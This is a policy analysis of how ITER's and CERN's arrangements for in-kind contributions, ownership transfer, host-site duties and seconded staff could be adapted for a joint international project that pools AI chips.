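A state that wanted to give chips to a joint project would need legal authority to take part, spend the money, sign the contracts and give the equipment away. It can set up an agency to do this quickly. The United States added ITER to an existing laboratory contract with a four-page modification and the treaty's annex, about six months after the treaty entered into force. European leaders had decided by November 2003 that their agency would be in Spain, but the Council did not create it until March 2007. More than one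 chip generation can pass in that time, so a state that needs to move quickly should probably use a national laboratory or computing center that already buys large computers.

Yearly budgets are a bigger problem for chips than for magnets. Suppose a cluster costs $600 million and a parliament grants $200 million a year. If the agency may not commit money before parliament grants it, as is generally the rule for American federal agencies, it has to buy the cluster in thirds. By the third year the manufacturer may be selling a different chip, leaving the project with a mix of chips that is harder to use for a single training run. Full funding at the start or legal authority to sign a multi-year contract would avoid this.

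ITER's terms on inventions would also need to change. The annex covers a supplier's earlier inventions as well as new ones. If a component contains patented technology that the project needs for operation or repair, the member has to license it free of charge to the others for public fusion research. A small engineering firm may accept that for a one-off order, but a leading chipmaker with more orders than it can fill almost certainly would not. A joint AI project needs the right to run the chip's software, get repairs and pass the warranty to a new owner, but not the right to copy the chip. An agreement on chips should therefore exempt standard commercial products from any duty to share designs, and require only transferable licenses and warranties.

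### Chips that somebody else owns

ITER's members order parts that have not been built yet, so nobody else has a claim on them, but most AI chips already have an owner, which is rarely a state. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, up from 40 percent in 2019.

A state can pass on only the title it has to a cluster. If a ministry leases the cluster, the leasing company owns it, and the ministry can only let the project use it until the lease ends, if the lease allows that. If a company has borrowed against a cluster it owns, it can usually sell the cluster, but the lender's claim follows the machines to the new owner unless the lender agrees to release it. A joint project that was later given those machines could lose them if the company missed a loan payment, even though the project had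 never dealt with that company.

Lenders have made large loans against AI chips. In August 2023 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, raised $2.3 billion in debt secured on Nvidia H100s. It arranged another $7.5 billion in May 2024 and $2.6 billion in July 2025. In a typical loan, a subsidiary owns the chips and holds the customer contracts, and the lenders have a claim on both. The lenders rely heavily on the customers' payments because used chips lose value quickly.

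Some AI developers do not own their chips. In October 2025, news organizations reported a financing plan of about $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A separate company would buy Nvidia chips, partly with debt secured by the chips, and rent them to xAI for five years. A government that wanted to contribute those chips would have to negotiate with the company that owned them, its lenders and xAI.

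These deals do not show what fraction of all AI chips secure loans. The largest technology companies have bought many of their chips with their own profits, and their lenders may have no claim on any particular machine. An agency would have to check who owns each cluster.

**Buying new chips** is closest to what ITER's members do and gives the state the clearest title. The agency should make sure that the seller does not keep ownership until the final payment and that no bank financing the purchase takes a claim on the chips. It can have the manufacturer deliver directly to the project, as European suppliers do at ITER. The disadvantages are that the agency must wait for delivery, needs all the money early and, for many destinations, needs an export license.

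**Buying capacity** is faster if a provider has machines to spare. The state pays a company for computing time and names the joint project as the user. Because the state never owns the chips, it can give the project only the rights in its contract, and only if the contract allows it. If the provider defaults on its loans, its lenders may take the chips and stop the service. The state should ask the lenders to promise in advance to honor its contract, as a shopkeeper might ask a landlord's bank to honor a lease. The state has some bargaining power because lenders want loans to be backed by long government contracts. For the same reason, buying capacity may lead the provider to borrow more against its chips.

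**Taking over existing machines** can be the most complicated option, although it sounds the quickest. The agency has to search the public registers for lenders' claims, have the owner pay off any loans, buy out any lease and deal with customers who have already paid for time. Suppose a company paid 100 million euros for a cluster two years ago and still owes 60 million. If the price of equivalent computing has halved since then, the cluster is worth about 50 million. The lender wants 60 million to release its claim, so either the owner adds 10 million of its own or the state overpays. If the project credits contributions at the current cost of computing, the state would get credit for only 50 million.

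A government might also be able to take the chips by compulsory purchase. It would normally have to pay compensation, and the owner, lenders and customers could dispute how much each should get. Machines that a state already owns outright, such as some public supercomputers, avoid these problems. But scientists are usually using them, so the state would have to decide whose work to stop.

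## From signed arrangement to change of ownership at ITER

A Domestic Agency may work on an item for years before the ITER Organization owns it. The two sides set the terms for the work and the handover in a Procurement Arrangement. The 2012 arrangement for two American measuring instruments and the structure that holds them is a convenient example because its main clauses, in *5.5.P4.US.01 Main* (Minihane, 2012), fit on 13 pages. A management annex, *5.5.P4.US.01 Annex A* (Minihane, 2012), governs tendering, inspections and quality control, and three technical annexes specify the items. The treaty prevails over any conflicting term in these documents.

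### Who designs the item

The main document lists what the United States must supply. For the laser instrument, the list includes lasers, mirrors, detectors, control software, test tools and spares for critical parts. The American agency must also complete a preliminary and then a final design for each of the three items before anyone makes them, and the ITER Organization holds design reviews along the way.

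The ITER Organization supervises the suppliers closely without signing contracts with them. It must approve the criteria for choosing a supplier, and it can send an adviser to the technical evaluation of the bids. The adviser normally does not need to look at the financial side, which fits a system where credit does not depend on cost. A supplier cannot start manufacturing until the ITER Organization has accepted its inspection plan and marked the steps it wants to witness. Because the reactor is a nuclear installation under French law, French safety inspectors have a right of access to the factories that make safety-critical parts, including those in the United States.

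In other arrangements the ITER Organization supplies finished drawings and the member's agency only has to make the part. The difference affects who pays when a part fails. Suppose a bracket cracks under load. If the maker followed the ITER Organization's drawing exactly, the mistake is in the drawing, and the agency has a good case for being paid to make a replacement. If the arrangement specified only the load the bracket had to carry, the agency's own engineers chose the shape, and the agency has to correct it at its own expense.

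An agency that receives only a performance target takes on more risk, but it has more freedom to find a cheaper design and keeps the saving. Finished drawings make it easier to fit together parts from different countries, but every revision reopens the question of who pays. This is how the ITER Organization's design changes came to cost Europe so much.

The American arrangement falls between these extremes. The agency designs the instruments, but they must fit an opening in the reactor that others designed, and the structure must also hold a European camera system. If the structure did not fit, the two sides could disagree about whether the fault lay in the American design or in the information it was based on.

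### Earning credit

Each of the three items has its own schedule of milestones for credit. When the agency reaches a milestone, it sends the ITER Organization a request with evidence. The ITER Organization then has 45 calendar days to answer, and if it does not, the request counts as approved. If it approves the request, it issues a credit note. If it refuses, it has to give reasons, and the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan that the ITER Organization agrees to.

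The ITER Organization also consents by default if it does not respond to an agency's plan for choosing a supplier within 15 calendar days, or to a proposed contract award within seven working days. These deadlines protect the members from a slow or overworked central office. Although an agency can earn credit through the ITER Organization's silence, the main document has no such rule for the tests an item must pass, so silence does not count as accepting a faulty laser.

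Credit affects how much cash a member pays. According to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report*, the organization adjusts its yearly calls for cash to account for any difference between the value of a member's in-kind contributions and that member's agreed share of construction.

| Member | Credit by the end of 2024 (kIUA) | Contribution called for 2024 (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 656.9 | 153.8 |
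| Japan | 357.6 | 24.2 |
| China | 190.0 | 30.8 |
| India | 184.8 | 38.5 |
| South Korea | 174.2 | 37.7 |
| Russia | 133.0 | 39.0 |
| United States | 110.4 | 61.6 |

The sums in the last column are mostly cash but include payments to the reserve fund and some short-term in-kind contributions, such as seconded staff. Among the six members with equal shares, Japan had the most credit and the smallest call, and the United States had the least credit and the largest call. The adjustment may reflect what each member has agreed to supply as well as what it has supplied so far. More than half of Japan's credit, 189.0 kIUA, is for work that Europe transferred to Japanese suppliers.

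The seven members together had earned 1,807 kIUA, about two thirds of the value of the equipment and buildings that negotiators assigned to them in 2006, ignoring later adjustments to the values.

### Delivery, acceptance and repairs

The agency must deliver the items to the ITER site and bears the risk of loss or damage until they arrive. If a ship sank with the instruments on board, the United States would have lost them and would presumably have to make new ones. Minihane encourages the agency to buy insurance but does not require it. The host pays for transport from the port of Marseille or the nearby airport, and the ITER Organization coordinates it, but the agency still bears the risk. The agency obtains any export license, and the ITER Organization obtains any import license.

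If the site is not ready for the items, the ITER Organization can ask to postpone delivery with at least 60 days' notice and a good reason. The agency then stores and maintains the items free of charge for 60 days, after which the two sides agree on how much of the agency's documented costs the ITER Organization will reimburse.

The ITER Organization takes over the risk and the ownership together, "upon delivery of the Items to the ITER Site, after the preliminary acceptance". This wording leaves a small gap, because the agency bears the risk until delivery and the ITER Organization bears it from preliminary acceptance. It is unclear who would pay if a laser were damaged after delivery but before the inspection.

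Much of the testing comes after that first inspection. Engineers test the instruments again where they are fitted into the structure, then at a special test facility, and finally at the ITER site. After installation and commissioning, they check the optics, electrical connections, vacuum seals and data flow. The items count as ready for operation only after these checks. The ITER Organization can therefore own an instrument for years before knowing whether it works in the reactor. It knows more about the structure, because the schedule in Minihane's annex puts assembly, a functional test and an environmental test before delivery.

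Since ownership passes so early, the agency remains responsible for defects after the transfer. It must repair or replace a defective item until first plasma or for two years, whichever ends sooner, and provide experts free of charge. The two years seem to run from preliminary acceptance, though the clause does not state this. If so, the agency's duty to repair or replace an instrument that arrived three years before the reactor started would end before anyone had used it.

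The ITER Organization must also provide reasonable evidence that the failure came from a manufacturing fault and not from storage, assembly or installation, which could be difficult if the item had spent years in a warehouse. The clause does not mention design faults, even though the American side designs the items. This is a serious omission for a first-of-a-kind instrument, because a lawyer could argue that the agency does not have to correct a poor design once the item has passed its first inspection.

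### If the agency does not deliver

If the agency cannot meet its obligations and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, the ITER Organization may end all or part of the arrangement and buy the items itself. The agency pays for this, including the administrative cost of taking over the work.

Suppose the United States stopped work with 3,000 IUA of credit still to earn. At the 2024 rate of 2,082 euros per IUA, that is worth about 6.2 million euros. The US agency would pay an agreed part of this sum within 60 days. The ITER Organization would then send quarterly statements of its actual costs, and the two sides would settle the difference. If the remaining work cost 10 million euros, the agency would pay 10 million in total.

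Members have transferred work to the ITER Organization, though not necessarily because an arrangement has failed. The organization received 0.9 million euros in 2023 and 9.0 million in 2024 from members that had done so, to cover the difference between the work's estimated cost and its credit value. An agency can also keep its responsibility for an item and pay the ITER Organization to do the work. By the end of 2024, the organization had received 498 million euros for such contracts and spent 285 million.

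The arrangement gives the ITER Organization little power over an agency that is late or refuses to pay. It sets no penalty for late delivery. Except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct, each side appears to bear its own losses, so if a late instrument left an assembly crew idle, the ITER Organization would probably have to pay for the lost time. The ITER Organization can withhold credit, but that will not influence a member that no longer cares about credit.

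Article 25 of the treaty, as published by the European Commission, covers disputes. The two sides first consult each other. Either can then request mediation by the chair of the ITER Council, or by a representative of an uninvolved member if the chair comes from a party to the dispute. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60, but can only recommend a solution. Arbitration requires the consent of both sides. The written duty to pay for replacements is clear, but a member that refused to pay could also refuse arbitration.

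### How typical the American terms are

The ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies signed 99 Procurement Arrangements between November 2007 and February 2014, according to the ITER Organization's *Aligning requirements for Procurement Arrangements*. All rely on a common set of management documents on subjects such as quality, safety, scheduling and design changes. The earliest arrangements predate most of these documents, so in 2013 the ITER Organization began to update the arrangements through one amendment per agency. By June 2014 it had signed amendments with China, Japan, South Korea and Russia that covered 43 arrangements.

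The American annex also appears to come from a template. Its summary describes the subject as a reflectometer, which is a different instrument. This suggests that someone copied the text from another arrangement without changing the name.

The procedures for tenders, inspections and changes are therefore probably much the same for every member. The terms on ownership and repairs may differ, because the common documents deal with management. For example, a concrete building cannot change hands on delivery to the site, as a crate of lasers can. The two-year limit on repairs and the change of ownership at preliminary acceptance are terms of this arrangement, and other agencies may not have accepted them.

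### What the ITER Organization gets as owner

Once the ITER Organization owns an item, it can keep it even if the member that supplied it changes government or changes its mind. Article 5 lets the organization hold property, and in a separate agreement all the members except the United States made that property immune from requisition, confiscation and expropriation. For instance, neither France nor Japan could lawfully seize a magnet at the site that Japan had supplied. The United States relies instead on its 2007 executive order.

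The ITER Organization has less freedom with the components it owns than an ordinary owner would. Article 8(3) allows it to use its resources, including these components, solely for the purpose and functions of the project, so it could not rent out a spare magnet to fund something else. Article 20 limits their use to peaceful purposes. The organization needs the Council's unanimous approval to offer anything as security for a loan, and it can sell or give away goods it imported tax-free only on conditions set by the members that granted the exemption. These limits make it safer for a member to give up ownership, because later managers cannot put the components to another use.

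Ownership also appears in the accounts, though the accountants start recording an item before the ITER Organization owns it. They enter each accepted milestone as an advance. When the ITER Organization has accepted all the milestones in an arrangement, sometimes with reservations, they move the total to work in progress. In 2024 work in progress rose by 588.8 million euros while advances fell by 373.1 million:

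588.8 − 373.1 = 215.7 million euros

This is the value of the year's in-kind contributions. The rest of the increase in work in progress came from milestones that the accountants had already recorded as advances.

The ITER Organization records these contributions at their agreed values because it has no better way to estimate what parts of an experimental machine are worth. It converts each value to euros at the rate for the year in which it accepts the contribution. At the 2024 rate, the three American items would be worth about 9.3 million euros.

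At the end of 2024, ITER valued the reactor in its accounts at 8.46 billion euros, of which 3.09 billion, or 37 percent, came from Procurement Arrangements. ITER says it receives nine tenths of its contributions in kind. The share in the accounts is lower partly because members had not finished delivering their parts. It is also lower because those parts are recorded at values based on 1990s estimates, adjusted for inflation, while the ITER Organization's own purchases, salaries and assembly work are recorded at actual cost. The balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to how much of the reactor the members have supplied.

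At the end of 2024, the ITER Organization had assets of 9.2 billion euros and liabilities of the same amount, because it treats contributions as revenue it has not yet earned. Once the reactor runs, the accountants will write down the machine and this liability together over the machine's useful life.

### What the ITER Organization does not get

The ITER Organization owns the instruments but not the inventions in them. The companies or laboratories that made those inventions can keep the patents, subject to the licenses their contracts require.

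Trade secrets have more protection than patents. The treaty's annex entitles the ITER Organization to a free and irrevocable license to use any confidential know-how, including manuals, that it needs to run and repair an item. The organization has to keep this information secret and pay for any damage caused by misusing it. The supplying member only has to use its best efforts to offer other members a commercial license or sell them the same item.

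Before awarding a supply contract, an agency must tell the ITER Organization about any existing technology that the item will contain. If more is discovered later, the agency must show why it could not have known. This prevents a supplier from winning a contract and then revealing that the buyer needs another license to repair what it has bought. The ITER Organization owns what its staff, including employees on secondment, invent there, and licenses it to all members.

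All these licenses continue if a member withdraws or the treaty ends. Article 26 has allowed any member except Europe, the host, to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, ten years after the treaty entered into force. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member that gave notice in March 2027 would leave at the end of 2028. It would still owe its full contribution to construction and, if it left after the reactor had started operating, its share of the dismantling cost.

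A departing member has no right to take its equipment home, because the treaty preserves the legal situation that existed before the withdrawal. Whatever the ITER Organization owned on the last day of membership stays where it is. The member would save little beyond its share of future running costs. These terms are strong, but they too depend on Article 25, so a departing member could refuse to pay the rest of its contribution without facing a court.

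The ITER Organization will not keep the reactor forever either. The treaty runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, for shutting the reactor down. That schedule no longer works, because the five-year shutdown would begin in 2037 and the reactor is not due to reach full operation until 2039. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years in total, but the decision must be unanimous, so any member could block it. The Council must also decide at least six years before the treaty expires, so by October 2036, before the reactor is due to reach full operation.

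After the final experiments, the ITER Organization has up to five years to bring the facility into an agreed condition and hand it over to France for dismantling. France will also receive a fund that the members pay into while the reactor runs, in proportion to their shares of the running costs. Once France accepts the facility and the fund, the ITER Organization has no further responsibility for the machine unless it and France agree otherwise. France must report its progress to the members and remains bound by the rule on peaceful use. The treaty gives the other members no share in what is left of the machine, which they are unlikely to want because it will be radioactive.

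### Adapting the terms to chips

A joint AI project could use much of this arrangement, but it would have to work faster. If the cost of equivalent computing halves every two years, chips lose about 4 percent of their value in the 45 days that the ITER Organization has to answer a credit request, and more than 5 percent during a 60-day postponement. ITER's terms let an agency recover only its storage costs, and only after the first 60 days. Chips in a warehouse would usually lose much more in value than they cost to store. An agreement should make the host or the project bear that loss if the data center is not ready on time.

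The project should be able to accept chips faster because they are easier to test than fusion instruments. It could run a new cluster at full load for a week or two, to expose many of the parts that would fail early, and take ownership only if the cluster passed. It would then know much more about the hardware than the ITER Organization does at preliminary acceptance. A two-year duty to repair would also be worth more, since it would cover two of the chips' roughly five useful years instead of two years in storage.

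The members would have to specify either a chip model or a level of performance, just as a buyer can give a manufacturer either a drawing to follow or a target to meet. If the project specifies one model, all its chips will work together easily, but the model may turn out to be a poor buy. Specifying performance lets each state choose its own chips, but the project may end up with a mix. For a single large cluster, the project should probably name the model.

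ITER's withdrawal rules would need the most rewriting for a shared computing project. Members must wait ten years before they can give notice, which is twice the working life of a chip, and few governments would commit for that long in such a fast-changing field. The rules also depend on a clear distinction between construction, which a departing member must still pay for, and operation, which it need not. A computing project replaces its main equipment every few years, so if the agreement treated new chips as a running cost, a member could leave just before an expensive replacement and owe nothing toward it. Members could avoid this by committing to one generation of chips at a time, with the option to leave between generations.

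An AI project would also end differently. France will inherit a machine that costs money to dismantle, and the members will help pay for the dismantling. The host of an AI project would inherit a building with cooling and a large grid connection, which could be worth more than when the project began. If the members copied Article 16, they would give the host a valuable property, so they should agree at the start on a price at which the host can buy it.

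## Sites, power and seconded staff

The ITER Organization owns the components it accepts, but not the land they stand on. Euratom, as host, has to provide a usable site for as long as the treaty lasts. Its duties are in the Annex on Site Support, in the treaty text published by the European Commission. Euratom may appoint another body to do the work, and planned to use an agency of France's atomic energy commission, but Euratom remains responsible if that body fails.

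### What the host provides

The host pays for:

- land, free of charge, with room to extend the buildings
- water, electricity, sewage and alarm systems up to the site boundary
- roads and bridges from the port of Marseille that can take the largest components, and the transport itself
- a power connection that can supply up to 500 megawatts (MW) in pulses and 120 MW continuously
- water cooling that can carry away 450 MW of heat on average
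- a high-capacity link to computer and telephone networks
- an international school for the children of staff

The two power figures are for different equipment. The magnets and plasma heating systems need large bursts of power during an experiment, while pumps and refrigerators run day and night. Maintenance on the connection must not interrupt the continuous supply. The cooling figure is higher than 120 MW because the pulsed equipment and the fusion reaction also release heat.

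The host must also arrange services such as medical care, buses, waste disposal and help with licensing, either free or at proven cost. A draft site support agreement, which the European Commission reproduced in its 2006 proposal, leaves the details to a joint committee that agrees on each year's needs and makes a five-year forecast. If the ITER Organization thinks a service is too expensive, it can hold a tender, in which the host's agency may bid like any other supplier.

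The negotiators' list of valued packages includes none of this support, so Europe seems to earn no credit for it. Europe does earn credit for the buildings, at 323.5 kIUA for the concrete ones and 68.8 kIUA for the steel-framed ones, together about 24 percent of what it owes for construction. Fusion for Energy hires the builders. Under the draft financial rules, a contribution in kind becomes the ITER Organization's property on acceptance unless the two sides agree otherwise. The organization would therefore own the buildings and lease the land under them, with the exclusive right to use that land.

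The host's duty to supply power ends at the site boundary. Inside it, members divide the job of supplying electrical equipment, as they do for the rest of the reactor. For example, China supplies the materials for the substation that feeds the pulsed systems, and Russia supplies switches worth 69 kIUA. A state on another continent can therefore contribute to a site's power supply.

CERN has two host states, Switzerland and France. The canton of Geneva provided the original site in the 1950s, and France provided adjoining land in the 1960s so the laboratory could expand across the border. Most of the Large Hadron Collider's tunnel is under France, which also supplies most of CERN's electricity. Like ITER, CERN runs its own facilities on land that its hosts provide.

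### How Europe won the site

By December 2003 the ITER talks had stalled over two candidate sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Ministers chose Cadarache in Moscow in June 2005, after Europe and Japan had agreed on what the losing side would receive. Europe agreed to transfer part of its work to Japanese suppliers, support a Japanese candidate for Director-General, and accept a Japanese share of the staff larger than Japan's share of the cost. Each side would also put 339 million euros (46 billion yen) into the Broader Approach projects in Japan.

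One of those projects included a supercomputer for fusion research at Rokkasho, which France supplied as part of Europe's in-kind contribution. It ran from 2012 to the end of 2016, about five years, which matches the working estimate for the service life of AI chips.

Japan got most of what Europe had promised. The first two Directors-General were Japanese, and Japan has earned credit for the transferred work. The promise about staff had much less effect. Japan's share of the staff was only 4 to 5 percent in 2023 and 2024, while Europe's was almost two thirds, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2024* (2025). Europe had agreed not to object to more Japanese staff, but it could not make people move to Provence. States negotiating over a shared site should probably value promised contracts and facilities more than promised posts.

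The bargain was expensive for Europe, which also took on the host's larger share of construction and the duties in the annex. But it ended an 18-month stalemate without changing the reactor's design or the size of Japan's share.

### Direct employees and secondees

ITER employs some of its staff directly, and its members second the rest. Article 7 of the treaty puts both groups under the Director-General's authority and forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government. Members must not try to influence them. Appointments last up to five years, and the Director-General must choose people for their qualifications while distributing posts adequately among members in relation to their contributions.

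Under the ITER Organization's staff regulations (2012), a secondment agreement with the Domestic Agency sets each secondee's duties, working conditions and length of stay. The ITER Organization may add a monthly allowance. It also sends its yearly appraisals to the Domestic Agency, and the home employer must consider them when setting the secondee's pay. This gives secondees a reason to do good work for ITER, but they may still expect their next promotion to come from home. A ban on instructions can do little to stop secondees from acting on their own guesses about what the home government wants.

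Article 8 counts seconded staff as a contribution in kind. Under the draft financial rules, their value depends on what the ITER Organization pays employees in comparable positions and on the direct costs of hosting the secondee. The organization's average labor cost in 2024 was about 171,000 euros per employee. Suppose a secondee fills a job at that cost and the organization deducts 21,000 euros for an allowance and other expenses. The member then earns credit for 150,000 euros, or about 72 IUA at the 2024 rate. The salary the home employer pays does not affect the credit, so a member with low wages can earn it cheaply.

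The ITER negotiators expected secondees to fill about half of the professional posts. The Council dropped that target in June 2008, and by the end of 2024 only 7 of ITER's 1,092 staff were secondees. Another 14 were direct employees whom Domestic Agencies paid the organization to hire for particular systems, such as cooling water. Research institutes had also assigned 218 "project associates", 160 of them from Indian institutes. Project associates may stay for up to six years but do not count as ITER staff.

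The human resources report does not explain why members second so few people. The staff regulations reserve some posts for direct employees, because French rules favor continuity in those posts. Secondees have a job to return to, whereas direct employees affected by ITER's 2026 staff cuts get three months' notice instead of nine, according to the trade union Renouveau & Démocratie (2026).

Ownership of an invention depends on where the inventor was working. If an engineer at a Japanese laboratory improves a magnet while building it for ITER, the laboratory can keep the patent. If the same engineer makes the improvement while seconded to ITER in France, the ITER Organization owns it and licenses it free to all members for fusion research. The same rule covers visiting researchers who work on ITER's general program, unless the Council agrees otherwise. Other visitors need a separate arrangement.

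CERN depends much more on people whom others pay. It has fewer than 3,000 staff but more than 10,000 visiting researchers, known as users, whose universities and laboratories still employ them. Their salaries do not reduce what their governments owe CERN. Institutes that want to take part in the experiments send them anyway, so CERN does not need to put a value on their time.

An AI project could use both approaches. Visiting researchers could run their own experiments on the project's computers at their institutes' expense, while the people who operate the cluster or train its main models should probably be direct employees. Secondment would help the project get specialists it could not afford to hire. But if a company paid an engineer a million euros a year and the project gave credit for 150,000, the company or its government would have to cover the difference. Giving credit for the full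 salary would reward members for paying higher salaries.

ITER's rule on inventions would also deter some employers. A company that lent a researcher to the project would not own any new training method the researcher developed there, and competitors in other member states might receive it free. The researcher could reveal the company's trade secrets to the project, or the project's secrets to the company. The secondment agreement should list the confidential methods each side already has and bar the researcher from some related work for a period after returning.

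### A site for AI chips

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI sites, has a planned capacity of about 1,200 MW, ten times ITER's continuous supply. The continuous supply is a better comparison than the 500 MW ITER can draw in pulses, because a data center needs power all the time.

A joint project could start with less power. If each Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 120 MW would run about 85,000 of them. That would be a large cluster for a public project, though well short of what the leading companies have.

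| Host's duty | ITER | Shared data center |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Free, with room to extend | The same |
| Transport | Roads for very large components | Needed mainly for transformers |
| Power | 120 MW continuous, 500 MW in pulses | Continuous, from a fixed date |
| Cooling | 450 MW of heat on average | About as much heat as the site draws in power |
| Network | One general duty to connect the site | Several separate routes, since members will work remotely |
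| Security | Alarms and emergency services | Guards, protection against spying and vetted staff |

The date of the power connection matters much more for AI chips than it did for ITER. The ITER annex sets no deadline for the connection, and the draft site support agreement asks for service installations only "as soon as possible" and excuses delays from causes beyond the host's control, including strikes and embargoes. The negotiators expected construction to take ten years, so they could leave the timing vague. If the cost of equivalent computing halves every two years, chips that wait a year for electricity lose about 29 percent of their value.

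Members should therefore time their chip orders to the connection date. If the connection is late, the host could use temporary generators, as xAI did with gas turbines at its site in Memphis, though these may cost more and pollute the air nearby.

ITER treats energy as a running cost that its members share, so the price of electricity affects all of them. A constant load of 120 MW costs about 63 million euros a year at 60 euros per megawatt-hour, and 105 million at 100 euros. Candidates to host a data center should have to offer a long-term electricity price along with the land. Unlike Europe at ITER, a host that can supply a lot of power quickly will probably want credit for it, and the other members would have good reason to agree. They could give credit for each megawatt available each year, so that the host earned nothing for an unfinished connection.

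An AI project would need new security rules. Under ITER's draft agreement, the organization must follow the host's rules for protecting the site, and members must arrange accreditation for staff who need the host's protected information. In an AI project, the most sensitive information would belong to the project itself. It would include the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A thief could copy the weights onto a few storage drives, so they would be much easier to steal than ITER's magnets.

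The host's security services may insist on vetting everyone who enters the building, which would let the host keep out other members' staff. Each member could instead vet its own nationals to a common standard. The host could object to a particular person, but it would have to give reasons, and the project's council would decide. Some governments may refuse to host on those terms, and members would then have to choose between accepting a less secure site and giving the host more control.

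### The host's leverage

A host state can stop a shared facility without owning any of it. The ITER Organization must obey French law on safety, licensing and the environment despite its immunities, and ITER Council decisions on these subjects also need Euratom's agreement. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator, as part of its ordinary work, withheld permission for an irreversible step in assembling the reactor until it had more evidence on safety.

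The treaty limits that power. Euratom cannot withdraw, and it pays for most cost increases caused by new French rules. The separate agreement on privileges and immunities, which applies in France because Euratom is a party, makes the organization's premises inviolable, so French officials cannot enter without permission. The parties also agreed to ease the entry of staff into their territory.

These protections would be weaker for an AI project because its host would have more to gain by breaking them. France could do little with a half-built reactor, but a government that seized a working cluster might be able to use it within days. The host could also cut off the power or refuse entry to another member's staff, and it would have leverage in any decision about sanctions.

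A second site in another country would reduce the damage if a host withdrew. If each site had half the chips and could work independently, neither host could stop more than half of the computing. CERN's two hosts share one collider, so either could stop it. Two sites could still work together on a training run, since Google has trained a model across several data centers. They would need very fast links and a way to continue separately if one host withdrew.

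A second site means more staff, another grid connection and another building to guard. If members could not afford this, they could at least store copies of the models abroad. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so storage would cost very little. However, each copy would give thieves another target, and members would still need access to other chips to run the models.

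Members could also require compensation. Suppose a host shuts down 70,000 chips for 30 days, and renting replacements costs 2 dollars per chip per hour:

70,000 × 24 × 30 × 2 = 100.8 million dollars

The host could deposit 100 million dollars with a neutral bank before the first chips arrived, and the bank could release the money if independent experts found that a shutdown had no valid safety reason. This would be stronger than ITER's system, in which a member can refuse arbitration. The deposit would probably discourage a host from using the power supply to win a minor dispute, but it would not stop a government that believed its national security was at stake. A second site would protect much better against that.

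## Accelerator parts and detectors given to CERN

The ITER Organization owns almost everything its members deliver, whereas the equipment at CERN has many owners because the accelerators and detectors are built in different ways. CERN's member states pay for the laboratory and the accelerators, almost entirely in cash. The founding convention obliges them to pay, in shares that depend on national income. A detector surrounds a point where the beams collide and records the particles that fly out. Groups of universities and laboratories, called collaborations, build the detectors under a memorandum of understanding with CERN, which usually takes part as one institute among many. The convention, in the text published by the Slovenian legal database Tax-Fin-Lex, provides for both kinds of work, since CERN is to run its own laboratories and also to organize and sponsor international cooperation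 in nuclear research.

### American magnets for the collider

The United States is not a member of CERN, but in December 1997 it agreed to supply goods and services worth $531 million for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and its detectors. The Department of Energy promised $450 million and the National Science Foundation $81 million, spread over eight years according to FermiNews (1998), the newsletter of the Fermilab physics laboratory near Chicago. Speakers at the signing put the American contribution at about 10 percent of the total cost, according to the American Physical Society's page *US CERN Agreement on the LHC*. Congress had canceled the country's own giant collider about four years earlier, and about a quarter of American experimental particle physicists were expected to use the LHC.

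The United States was to provide $331 million for the detectors and $200 million for the accelerator. The accelerator money included $110 million for equipment that national laboratories would build and $90 million for purchases from American companies (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 1997). Energy Secretary Federico Peña promised that the work would be done in the United States.

The laboratories built the magnets that squeeze the beams just before they collide, with one set for each side of four collision points. CERN and DOE's *Implementing Arrangement to the Accelerator Protocol Between CERN and the U.S. DOE* (2002) gives a delivery date for each set, from December 2003 to August 2005. It also gives a July 2001 deadline for deciding whether the United States would supply another group of magnets.

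That flexibility mattered because the United States had capped its contribution at $531 million. At ITER, by contrast, it promised one eleventh of the reactor whatever the cost, and its bill has roughly tripled since 2005. With a cap, the two sides can shorten the list of parts if prices rise, and CERN has to pay for anything left out. On 30 June 2008 the American agencies announced they had completed their contribution on budget and before a September deadline, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008). A cap makes it easier to stay on budget, and one of the contributed focusing magnets had failed a test in 2007, but Congress never faced a bill several times larger than it had expected.

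CERN runs the magnets as part of its own machine, but delivering equipment to a foreign laboratory does not by itself determine who owns it. Fermilab's *Property Management Lifecycle of Property Located at Foreign Institutions* (2024) requires equipment sent abroad to have either a loan agreement or a form recording that the shipment supports Fermilab's mission. A state that wants the recipient to become the owner should therefore specify in the agreement which event transfers ownership, as ITER's members do.

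Japan, India, Russia and Canada also contributed to the collider (CERN, 1997). Japan's KEK laboratory made half of the main focusing magnets next to the collision points, and Fermilab made the other half. India supplied small correcting magnets and thousands of adjustable jacks to support the large ones. Canada supplied about 50 room-temperature magnets.

At the signing, CERN's Director-General, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, said that non-members' contributions would bring the collider to full energy three years earlier. The claim is credible, though he had every reason to praise the contributions that day. In 1994 CERN's Council had approved a plan to start with only two thirds of the main bending magnets and add the rest later, because members could not afford more at first.

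Some non-members that helped build the collider also pay less to run detectors. When institutes from member states run a detector, CERN pays their share of the energy costs. Under CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002), it also pays part of this share for non-members that contributed to the accelerator.

The United States is also contributing to the collider's current upgrade, under an addendum dated April and May 2017 (United States and CERN, *Scientific and technical cooperation*). Fermilab manages the work (DOE, *Memorandum of Understanding between FNAL and the European Organization for Nuclear Research*). American laboratories are making about half of the new focusing magnets, and CERN is making the rest. According to slides by Carcagno (2014), an American panel that advises on particle physics concluded that the upgrade could not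 happen without American skill in high-field magnets. The panel was arguing for American funding, so it may have overstated the case. But even a large central budget like CERN's cannot quickly replace a partner that has spent years learning to make a difficult part.

The legal commitment behind these magnets is fairly weak. The upgrade's addendum was signed under DOE, NSF and CERN's *Co-operation Agreement concerning Scientific and Technical Co-operation in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2015), which makes all cooperation subject to the availability of funds. The parties must settle most disputes by consultation and may not take them to any outside forum, so CERN could do little beyond objecting if Congress stopped paying.

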